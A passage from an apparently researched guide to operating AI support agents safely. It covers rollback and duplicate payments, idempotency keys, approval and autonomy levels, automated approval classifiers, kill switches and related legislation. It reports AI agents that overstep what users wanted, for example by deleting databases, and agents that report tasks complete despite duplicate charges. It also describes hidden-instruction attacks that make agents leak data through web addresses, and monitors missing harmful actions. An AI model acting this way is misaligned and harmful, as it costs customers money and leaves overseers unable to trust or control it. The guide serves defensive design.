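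Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of trouble with tool calls from 12 agent frameworks, and found that none of them guaranteed an outside action would happen exactly once. Users of CrewAI reported emails sent twice, and users of n8n reported repeated charges. Google's documentation warns that rewinding a session doesn't undo effects outside it. A report from the code editor Cursor describes a different kind of problem, in which an undo command also reversed other agents' work. Because the reports vary, the survey shows that the weakness is widespread but not how often it costs anyone money. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested five checkpoint systems in *Safe to Resume?* and found similar rollback failures across different designs.

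An approval that an agent has already used can also reappear after a restore, so the service that accepts approvals should keep its own record of the used ones.

Restoring a checkpoint often doesn't fix the original fault either. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. AgentRewind's account of the failed attempt addresses this problem, but a restored agent also needs a reliable record of what it has already done to the outside world.

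### Replaying the recorded result

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping such a record outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the logged ones on the details that express its purpose, such as the amount and the recipient, and ignore those that naturally change, such as the reference. If the agent asked again to send $500 to Bob, the program would return the recorded result without sending the bank another request. If the agent asked to pay someone else, the program would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task.

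The paper doesn't implement or test this fix. The comparison is the doubtful part, because a model could mistake a genuine second payment for a repeat and report success without sending Bob the money.

Other systems use recorded results without a model's judgement. AgentRewind, for instance, answers repeated outside calls from its log. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes a stricter method for agents that write short programs to call their tools. If the agent corrects a program and reruns it, the system returns the stored result of any change the earlier run already made. If the new program alters the details or order of those changes, the system stops replaying and goes back to making calls one step at a time. This exact matching avoids wrong guesses, but it would not recognise Bob's second transfer if the reference were among the details compared.

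### How agents handle uncertain payments

Li (2026) measured a closely related problem on a much larger scale in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, but did not test ACRFence's comparison. In 25,930 runs, Li had nine models use six simulated services for tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases, and interfered with some of the requests. A ledger recorded every completed action, so a double charge counted even if the agent later refunded it.

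| What happened to the first request | What the agent could see | Runs with a duplicate, six strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded but the reply was lost | A timeout, and usually the completed action when it checked | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way | A timeout, and nothing when it checked | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | An ordinary success message | 74% |

The strong models handled a lost reply well because they checked whether the action had happened before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of runs. An instruction that every action should happen exactly once also helped. When Li removed it, the duplicate rate for six of the models rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve.

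Li proves that checking can't solve the second case. Suppose the refund service has no keys and the agent's request times out. The request may be lost, or it may be stuck in a slow system that will pay in ten minutes. Until then, the agent sees only a timeout and an order with no refund in either case. An agent that always completes its task has to resend the lost request, so it will also resend the slow one, and the customer will receive £76.

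The agent could avoid this by waiting, if the shop knows the longest time a request can take. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the correct result in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the correct result in only 84% of runs, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes.

Keys worked better, cutting the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% when Li changed the services to accept one on every action that repetition could duplicate. Nothing else was changed, and the rate fell because the agents nearly always used the keys. Among late requests, the agent reused the original key in 432 retries, none of which caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and the service performed the action twice each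 time.

Some safeguards made matters worse. Many software libraries automatically resend a request that times out, before the model sees any error. With this switched on, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In another test, models were told that the harness would check before any retry. One strong model then passed fewer uncertain cases to a human, and its duplicate rate on late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

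In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the shop would have to compare the payment company's records with its own orders to find the extra refunds.

### One key for each intended action

Li's agents could copy the key when they retried because their first request was still in their context. An agent restored from a checkpoint made before that request would have no key to copy. Li suggests that the harness keep one key for each intended action and use it in place of any new key the model writes on a retry. The harness would have to store these keys outside the checkpoint, or a restore would erase them.

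The harness also needs to recognise when a new request has the same purpose as an old one. It could compute the key from facts that stay the same between attempts, such as the order number and the item. If it included the model's written reason for the refund, a slight change in wording would produce a new key and a second payment. But the order number and the item can't distinguish between two identical kettles in one order. If the second kettle cracked a week after the first, the payment company would treat its refund as a repeat and never pay it. The shop could avoid both mistakes by giving each damage report its own claim number and computing the key from that.

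A stable key would also expose some errors in the restored agent's request. Stripe, for example, rejects a request that reuses a key with different details. If the agent refunded £38 and then, after a restore, requested £35 under the same claim number, the second request would fail and an employee could investigate.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested keys that a program computed from the task and the details of the call, using 12 workflows in which an action succeeded but the reply was lost. Retrying without keys caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Adding keys lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services recognised them. With keys, those three produced no duplicates.

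A log on the agent's side helped even less, with duplicates in 52% of trials. It recorded that the agent had sent a request but not whether the service had acted on it, so the program tried again. ACRFence's log would do better in the example of Bob's transfer, because the bank's reply arrived before the crash. If the crash had come before the reply, the log would have left the same uncertainty.

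Most of these trials used two small open models, but the limits on keys and logs come from the services and would apply to stronger models too. Sah and colleagues also define a fault much like Bob's transfer, in which the agent crashes after learning of a success but before saving it. Neither they nor Li tested it, so it is still a reasonable inference that harness-held keys help after a checkpoint restore.

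Email services often accept no key, so the shop would have to keep its own record. The harness could write "sending" before it passes an email to the mail service and "sent" afterwards. If it crashes between the two, the entry will still be marked "sending" when it restarts, and it will have no certain way to tell whether the email went out. It should probably send a confirmation email again, since a second copy is only a minor nuisance. For a refund through a payment company that doesn't accept keys, it should stop and have an employee check the payment account, allowing time for a late request to appear.

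## When should an agent be allowed to act with less approval?

Several of the safeguards described so far end with an employee checking something, such as a refund whose first request timed out. Checking every refund takes time, so the shop will eventually want its agent to pay some of them without approval. On Gupta's three-setting scale, the agent suggests an action, prepares it for a person to confirm, or carries it out. The shop would be moving its refund tool from the second setting to the third.

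This change can affect customers more than a new prompt would, even though the prompt, model and tools stay the same. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong refund in 4% of cases and employees catch three quarters of these mistakes, so customers see an error rate of 1%. Removing the confirmation step raises that rate to 4%. Gupta calls autonomy the "single biggest blast radius dial", meaning the setting that most affects how much damage a fault can do. The shop should therefore test a higher autonomy level in its own canary, as it would a new prompt.

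Anthropic raised the autonomy of its coding agent in stages. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic first offered this mode as an option. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans on 14 August, while Enterprise administrators got more time to review the change. Users who had already set a different default kept it. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, but scripted runs still start in a mode that requires approval.

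### Two scales of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. Three of the levels roughly match Gupta's settings.

| Gupta's setting | Closest role for the user | How the two differ |
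|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Operator (level 1) | The operator also plans the whole task |
| Prepare for confirmation | Approver (level 4) | The agent asks only about obstacles and consequential actions |
| Execute | Observer (level 5) | The observer can read the logs and use an off-switch, but can't change the agent's course |

Feng and colleagues' other two levels have no equivalent in Gupta's scheme. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At level 3, the user is a consultant who gives advice while the agent leads. Gupta's settings are more practical for a feature flag because they apply to one action, while Feng and colleagues' levels describe a whole task. For example, an agent that edits notes on its own but asks before each refund has two of Gupta's settings at once and sits at about level 4.

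The five levels are also an awkward fit for a support agent. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, which at the shop is the customer. A customer who wants a refund can't be relied on to judge whether the shop should pay it, so the approver has to be an employee.

### Tying approval to reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a default approval policy for each of their five classes of action.

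| Class | Default policy | Effect on the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Act alone | It reads orders freely |
| R1, restorable | Act, then notify someone | It edits staff-only notes and reports the edits |
| R2, compensable | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | It gives small amounts of store credit |
| R3, hard to recover | Ask every time | An employee confirms each card refund |
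| R4, irreversible | Never act alone | An employee authorises each email |

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) applies a similar rule to a system that responds to attacks on computer networks. The system can gather information without asking anyone. It can also take reversible measures, such as quarantining a mailbox, once a second agent has checked the evidence. Irreversible measures need a person's approval. For every action it proposes, the system must also write a script to reverse it, which an analyst can run with one click.

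The paper isn't consistent about the middle tier. Elsewhere it says that any change to infrastructure or configuration needs a person's approval, which would leave little for the system to do alone. The experiments measured how accurately and quickly the system detected attacks and recommended a response. They didn't test the reversal scripts or compare the tiers with any other approval rule, so SENTINEL-RL illustrates the policy without showing that it works.

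### Why the strict rule would stop the support agent

Sending email is in R4, and on a strict reading so is every chat reply to a customer. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, each with one email and four replies, and an employee needs 20 seconds to check each message. The checks would take about 278 hours a day, the work of 35 full-time employees. The agent would only be drafting messages, and the shop would still need a large support team.

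The rule is much less burdensome for other kinds of agent. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made by agents on the company's public API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. By contrast, 21% of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are in R4. The two sources define irreversibility differently, but agents evidently use most of their calls to read and edit. Nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, where an agent can work for a long time before it does anything irreversible.

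Since the class does not depend on harm, the shop needs another way to let routine emails through. An employee could approve a fixed template once. The harness would fill in the recipient from the order and the amount from the payment record, and the model could choose the template but not change it. Waghmare and Sufi let a person explicitly authorise an R4 action, but standing permission for thousands of future emails is a loose reading of that rule. Their rules also forbid a company from moving a disclosure to a lower class. The shop would do better to record an exception for a harmless but irreversible action than to treat the email as reversible.

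Templates can't cover free conversation. For chat replies, the shop has to accept some irreversible mistakes and focus on making the serious ones difficult. For example, it could deny the agent access to other customers' records and have an employee review any promise of money.

### What the replay of recorded runs found

Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks to estimate how often it would interrupt an agent. One benchmark, AgentDojo, hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, and the other, tau-squared-bench, simulates customer service. Every run used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the estimates may not apply to current agents.

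A program counted the recorded calls for which a given policy would have required approval. The tested version of the reversibility policy requires approval for every call in R2, R3 and R4. It also has a session guard, which records whether the agent has read any data. Once the agent has read data, the guard classifies any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

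| Policy | Requests for approval in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions covered, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Plain read/write rule | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility policy with session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 |

The 29 harmful actions come from 949 runs with hidden instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could link the success to a particular action in 29 of those 47.

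The session guard covers 11 extra harmful actions, all because of how it treats web pages. The read/write rule allows an agent to load a page because this looks like reading, but the request goes to someone else's server, and the page's address can carry information. An attacker could trick an agent that has just read a customer's notes into opening an address that contains them. The guard requires approval for such a visit because the agent has already read data. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reads, coverage fell back to 18.

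The five classes therefore added no coverage in this test. A read/write rule with the same precaution about web visits would probably have covered the same 11 actions. The precaution added only 13 approval requests across the ordinary runs, but an agent that opens hundreds of pages would need approval far more often unless someone maintained a list of approved sites.

Waghmare and Sufi had hoped the classes would reduce interruptions, but they didn't. The agent would have asked about 1.6 times per ordinary run. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 (15%) would have finished without a request. Saving copies of files before the agent changed them, which moves some edits into R1, removed just one request. The replay also can't show what a person would have decided, so an action counts as covered if the policy would have asked about it, even if the person would have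 approved it.

### People approve by habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless. To test this, the company hired 1,053 people for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the people reviewing the 29 harmful actions in the replay had rejected them at the same overall rate, they would have stopped about four.

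The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than a shop employee approving a refund. The decline during a session is more worrying for the shop, because its employees would see hundreds of similar requests a day.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%). Adding an inattentive person to the automatic check would therefore have made almost no difference.

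One remedy is to ask less often, about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. The shop could show an employee the order, the customer's photograph, the proposed refund and the email on one screen, instead of asking about each tool call. *Approval Laundering* (2026) found in tests of Claude Code that an approval may also fail to cover the action that follows, so the harness should tie each approval to an exact recipient, amount and text.

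The shop can measure its reviewers' attention as Anthropic did, by occasionally putting a wrong refund in the queue and blocking the payment if an employee approves it. If employees catch few of these, confirmation gives little protection, and the shop shouldn't count their approvals as evidence that the agent is reliable.

Another remedy is to supervise without approving each step. In Anthropic's field data, users do this more as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic argues from this that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. The company benefits from agents that need less attention, but the rise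 in interruptions suggests that its experienced users are still watching.

Interruption works less well for the shop than for a programmer, who can watch Claude Code and test its work before releasing it. Nobody at the shop watches 10,000 conversations, and an email is sent before anyone can interrupt. On Anthropic's public interface, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, but this is an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The share was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%).

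### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that decides which actions need approval partly by how reversible they are. Tools that only read or search run without approval. Edits inside the user's project also need no approval, because programmers can review them with version control. A second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

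The classifier first applies a fast yes-or-no filter to each action, then sends only the flagged actions to a slower stage that reasons about them. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions. Across both stages, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

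In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic calls the system an improvement for people who skip approvals, but "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

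Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if the two modes were equally safe.

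The shop couldn't copy this design directly. Claude Code's classifier looks for permission in the user's messages, which makes sense when the user owns the project. But a customer who writes "refund me £500" doesn't have the authority to approve that refund. A classifier for the support agent would have to check each action against the order and the shop's policies, and treat the customer's message as a claim to verify.

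### Small steps and serious reversible actions

Approval rules that check each action separately can miss harm that builds up over many actions. Suppose the shop lets its agent give a customer £5 of store credit without approval. If a faulty prompt leads the agent to do this in 400 conversations a day, the shop loses up to £2,000 a day, and it can't recover credit that customers have already spent. Waghmare and Sufi's pre-approved budget for R2 deals with this if it limits the total across all conversations. The shop could allow £5 per customer and £200 a day overall, and send requests beyond either limit to an employee.

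A money budget doesn't cover every harm that builds up over many small actions. The 40 notes with the mistaken 90-day return policy were each easy to correct, but together they changed what the shop had promised its customers. Limiting how many similar edits a new version can make before an employee reads a sample would catch some of these mistakes. The session guard handles another case by making an agent's permission to send a message depend on whether it has already read private data.

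A reversible action can also do serious damage before anyone reverses it. A network defence system might isolate the only server that translates website names into addresses. Reconnecting it is simple, but until then much of the network is unusable. Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe testing each proposed measure on a simulated copy of the network to catch such mistakes. They also list disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although someone can plug it back in, which suggests that they were sorting measures by severity.

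Waghmare and Sufi accept this objection and say that their classes don't replace an assessment of severity. A company can combine the two by comparing what a confirmation costs with what it saves. Confirmation pays for itself when

p × c × L > k,

where p is the chance that a proposed action is wrong, c is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from a mistake after any recovery, and k is the cost of the check. For the shop's refunds, p is 4%, c is 75% and L is £38, so each check saves £1.14 on average. At £15 an hour, a two-minute check costs 50p and is worth making. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of mistakes, as in Anthropic's study, the same check would save 21p and cost more than it saved.

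Suppose a template email is wrong 1% of the time and a wrong one costs the shop £2 in follow-up work. Even a perfect reviewer would save only 2p per email, less than the 8p cost of a 20-second check. The calculation therefore supports letting the agent send these emails without approval, even though they can't be unsent. The calculation is less useful for rare disasters, because the shop can't estimate well how likely they are and may not survive the loss, so a limit in code is safer.

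### What should raise, lower or reset the level

The best evidence for giving an agent more autonomy comes from the period when people still confirm its actions. The shop can record each refund the agent proposes, what the employee decided, and whether a later check against the order found the decision correct. About 300 independently checked refunds without a mistake would put the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, though the shop would need far more to rule out rarer faults. Before reducing approval, the shop should also test its recovery procedure and show that it can detect a wrong refund before the loss grows. Permission should cover only the kind of case the evidence covers, such as refunds under £50 on damaged goods.

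Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a person gives it gradually more help until it reaches the threshold, and the amount of help determines its autonomy level. The evaluation measures how much human involvement the agent needs to finish its work but not how much harm it does when it fails, so an agent shouldn't be allowed to pay refunds just because its success rate is high.

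Lowering the level of autonomy should take much less evidence than raising it. If the shop wrongly restores confirmation for a day, it loses some staff time, whereas waiting for statistical certainty could mean hundreds of wrong payments. One serious mistake, a rise in the number of proposals employees reject, or a change to the refund provider's tool would be reason enough. Claude Code lowers autonomy automatically within a session. When an action is blocked, the agent normally looks for a safer route, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

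Earlier evidence about an agent may no longer apply when its prompt or model changes. Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates", issued by an outside body, that set the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover a particular model, prompt, set of tools and environment, and a change to any of them would require renewal, with a faster process for minor updates. However, it is hard to tell in advance which updates are minor. Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code was a single line, and Nubank had to change its prompt when it moved to GPT-5.

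The shop can attach the autonomy level to the configuration version, so that a prompt change doesn't return the whole agent to confirmation. Otherwise, an agent whose prompt is edited weekly would rarely get to act without confirmation. The old version can still pay small refunds without confirmation, while the new one needs confirmation during its canary. If the canary has 500 conversations a day and a tenth of them lead to a refund, employees confirm 50 refunds a day and reach 300 in six days. A new model should normally go through the full process, but replayed cases and a shorter period of confirmation may be enough for a small prompt edit.

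During the canary, the shop has to compare the refunds that the two versions propose, not the ones it pays. Employees correct some of the new version's mistakes before payment, so the new version could look safer than the old one even if it makes more mistakes.

A fallback model needs its own autonomy level, since it may never have issued a refund at the shop. If the flag that selects the fallback model also makes refunds require confirmation again, the agent can keep answering questions while refunds wait for an employee.

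## Does an emergency shutoff stop an agent that is already running?

If a fault is serious enough, the shop has to stop its agent altogether. A shutoff may not do this even when it works as designed. For example, a switch that only blocks new sessions leaves every open conversation running, including those where the agent is paying refunds.

### What an operator can turn off

An operator can refuse new sessions, block one tool, halt running agents or cut off access to the model. Each of these affects work in progress at a different point.

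| What the operator turns off | When it affects an open conversation | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| New sessions | Never | Every open conversation, with all its tools |
| One tool, such as refunds | When the agent next requests that tool | The rest of the agent's work |
| Running agents | At the next decision point | A tool call already under way, and any sub-agent that bypasses the controls |
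| The model | When the harness next calls the model | Tool calls that the model has already requested |

Halting every agent interrupts every open conversation. If the shop's 10,000 daily conversations last ten minutes each, about 70 are open at any moment (10,000 × 10 ÷ 1,440). Those 70 customers would have to wait for an employee, and about seven more would arrive every minute. If the fault only involves refunds, blocking the refund tool stops the loss while the agent keeps answering questions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers, likewise suggests looking for the least disruptive intervention that will end the incident.

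Some commercial products let the operator choose how much to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Blocking them is a useful second barrier, because a payment company will refuse a cancelled key even if the harness never reads the flag. But operators can only block credentials they know the agent has, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. The shop should also give its agent a separate payment key, because blocking one shared with the website would close the checkout too.

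An agent can keep acting after an operator cuts off its model. If the model's last reply requested three refunds, the harness can issue all three without calling the model again. If the operator has set up a fallback model, the harness may also treat the cutoff as an outage and send the conversation to the fallback, which then follows the same faulty prompt. The flag that halts the agent therefore has to override the one that chooses the model.

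*Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?* (Hemingway, 2026) recommends keeping shutoff controls outside the agent's reasoning, which rules out simply telling the model to stop.

### Why the agent doesn't stop at once

The harness reads the halt flag only where a programmer has written a check. Between checks, it is usually waiting for the model or a tool to reply, and changing the flag has no effect until the next check. Once the harness has sent a refund request, the payment company's computers carry it out, and the harness can block only later requests.

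The wait can be longer than the average tool call suggests. Suppose a task consists of nine calls that take 2 seconds each and one that takes 102 seconds. The average call takes 12 seconds, so a team might expect a typical wait of about 6. But an operator who presses the switch at a random moment will probably do so during the long call, because it takes up most of the task. To find the average wait, the team adds the squares of the call lengths and divides by twice the total time:

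(9 × 2² + 102²) ÷ (2 × 120) = 43.5 seconds.

Adding checks inside the slowest tools shortens the wait. A tool that sends 10,000 emails at 50 a second needs 200 seconds to finish. If it reads the flag after every 100 emails, it stops within about two seconds of the flag changing.

Nobody can add a shutoff check partway through a single request to another company. The PocketOS founder says the deletion of its database took nine seconds, while in Gupta's simulation of a shutdown the first alert arrives after 15 seconds. Gupta lists the PocketOS and Replit deletions among the incidents that a kill switch would have changed, but at PocketOS a switch could only have prevented further damage. Saving the database would have required a control that acts before the request is sent, such as a narrower token or required approval.

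### From fault to stop

The time between a fault and the end of the harm has four parts:

total delay = detection + human decision + propagation + wait for the next check.

Propagation is the time the new flag value takes to reach every server. In Gupta's simulation, an invented example, an agent gets stuck in a loop and its tool calls climb rapidly from the normal four to eight a minute. A program monitoring the rate alerts the operator at 15 seconds, the operator presses the switch at 22 seconds, and the running processes stop at 26 seconds.

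| Stage | Time in the simulation | What could lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 seconds | The fault doesn't change any figure that the team watches |
| Human decision | 7 seconds | The operator is asleep, unsure or not authorised |
| Propagation and wait for the next check | 4 seconds | Servers seldom reread their flags, or a tool call is slow |

If the shop's agent were issuing one £38 refund a second, it would pay 26 refunds in that time, or £988. If the operator took two hours to decide, the agent would pay 7,200 refunds in those two hours alone, or £273,600. Cutting the last stage from four seconds to one would prevent only three refunds, so the shop has much more to gain from faster detection and decisions.

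Detection was the problem in the incident that inspired the simulation. By Gupta's account, two of four cooperating agents looped for eleven days in November 2025 and ran up a $47,000 bill. The agent system never raised an alarm, and a billing threshold finally caught the loop. A rate alert might have caught it much sooner, but it would not catch a support agent that pays a normal number of refunds to the wrong customers.

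People may also hesitate after an alert. In July 2025, xAI took at least three hours to disable Grok's replies after its staff first saw the antisemitic posts. In June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during an evaluation, and on-call staff decided not to stop the run, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Specialists Hall interviewed for *What even is an AI kill switch?* expect decisions about shutting down AI systems to remain difficult. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that people may have to act before they have all the information. Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND says companies have little incentive to use even a simple switch, because a shutdown harms their operations and competitive position.

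A narrow stop makes the decision easier. If the shop normally pays 1,000 refunds a day, blocking the refund tool for an hour delays about 42 of them. At £2 each in extra work, a false alarm costs about £84. An hour of runaway refunds could cost £136,800 (3,600 × £38), so blocking the tool is worthwhile even if only one alarm in a thousand is genuine. The shop could let the rate monitor block refunds automatically and have a person decide whether to halt the whole agent.

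A shutoff can reach some servers late or not at all. If each server rereads its flags every 30 seconds, some agents stop almost immediately while others continue for half a minute. An agent whose server has lost contact with the flag service may not stop at all. For data-centre chips, Nitzberg suggests letting them run only while they receive a message from the authorities every minute. The shop could do the same in software by giving its agent permission to issue refunds for one minute at a time. A lost connection would then block refunds instead of leaving them on, but any outage of the flag service would block them too.

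### What a sudden stop leaves behind

Suppose a customer asks the support agent to merge two accounts. The agent locks both against other edits, takes £38 of store credit out of the old account, adds it to the new one, and queues a confirmation email. If an operator kills the program after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the customer is £38 short. The accounts may also stay locked, which would stop employees from correcting the balance. If the operator kills the program after the email is queued, the email may still go out, because a separate program sends queued messages.

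The shop can prepare for each of these problems. It can make the withdrawal and the deposit a single database transaction, so that both happen or neither does. It can make locks expire after a few minutes. But an agent that resumes after its lock has expired could overwrite an employee's correction, so it has to lock the account again and reread it before continuing. The queue needs its own off switch, and someone should review the waiting messages before the shop turns the queue back on, or customers may receive the faulty agent's emails a day late.

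Letting each agent finish its current step avoids much of this cleanup, provided the step ends at a safe point. For the merged accounts, the step has to include both halves of the transfer. This usually costs little. If all 70 open conversations were in the middle of a refund, finishing the refunds would pay out at most £2,660. An immediate halt would save little of that money, because the payment company would already have the requests. The halt would mainly lose the replies, and employees would have to check up to 70 payments by hand.

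Letting an agent finish its current step is the wrong choice when that step is doing the damage, such as emailing 10,000 customers the wrong return policy. A frozen tool may also never finish. A sensible default would be to give each agent about ten seconds to reach a safe point, then kill its process, and to provide a separate control for an immediate halt.

Either way, employees need a list of the tasks that were open and the last completed action in each. The detailed event logs that Hemingway recommends would supply this list. Stopping the agent doesn't undo finished refunds and emails, so the list also shows which of them were mistakes and need a compensating action.

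### Drills, alerts and targets

A kill switch can stop working without anyone noticing. Gupta describes a switch that a team installs on the first day and never tests. Six months later, a change to the settings system has broken it, and the team finds out during an emergency.

The shop could test its switch by running conversations on copies of its systems and pressing the switch at awkward moments, such as during a slow tool call or just after the agent has started a sub-agent. The team should use the tools' logs to measure how long requests keep arriving, because the dashboard shows only that the flag has changed. It should also check for leftover locks and queued emails, and practise restarting the agent. If the team runs these drills monthly, a switch that breaks at a random time will stay broken for about two weeks on average before anyone finds out.

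Gupta wants every press of the switch to immediately alert the people responsible for the product. The operator would not wait for their reply first, because that would slow the decision. Gupta also wants a record of who changed which flag and when. In one of the talk's storyboards, the record includes the active sessions affected, so the shop's employees would know which customers to contact.

Gupta offers the time-to-mitigation targets as starting points for teams to adjust. At one refund a second, the agent would issue 300 refunds (£11,400) in the five minutes allowed for a shutdown, and 1,800 (£68,400) in the 30 minutes allowed for a prompt rollback. The shop should therefore block the refund tool first and then restore the old prompt.

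Another target is zero activations a week, with an investigation if there are more than two. The shop would have to count drills separately. A target of zero could also discourage operators from pressing the switch when they are unsure, and a week without activations may only mean that nobody detected a fault. Recording how long each activation took and whether it turned out to be necessary would be more informative.

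### What the law would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. If it doesn't pass by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January.

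The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The shop would therefore be exempt, but its model supplier might not be. A covered company would have to be able to stop running the model, end or suspend access for particular users, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

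If DHS determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order a company to act. Such incidents include loss of control, interference with a lawful shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The response would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

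A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would then have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would count as refused. Businesses that depend on the model could therefore lose it for a week before the company received a first answer, although the company could also go to court.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. An agent that halts with a transfer half finished and two accounts locked is arguably not in a safe state. An ordinary customer-support agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but the rule is still a good design standard. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September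 2026, as Hale (2026) reports in *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'*.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who may use them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. The American bill settles who gives the order but leaves the other two points fairly open. Its definition of loss of control includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, however little harm results. Read literally, that could include a support agent that tries to please customers by giving them unauthorised discounts. The requirement of a proportionate response should rule out a nationwide shutdown over a few discounts, but much would depend on DHS's judgement.

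Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in a security breach at Hugging Face, another AI company, but it is uncertain whether the bill would have applied to that breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside an OpenAI test, whereas the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. It adds that the model involved was unreleased, while the bill covers systems offered to others.

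An order may also go to a company that can't carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the organisation with technical control of a switch may not be the one that developed or owns the AI system. If the shop's agent runs on a cloud company's servers and uses another company's model, the model supplier can block the agent's calls to its model but can't halt the agent's process or recall refund requests the agent has already sent. The bill doesn't specify what should happen to tasks already in progress.

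### Shutting down a model everywhere

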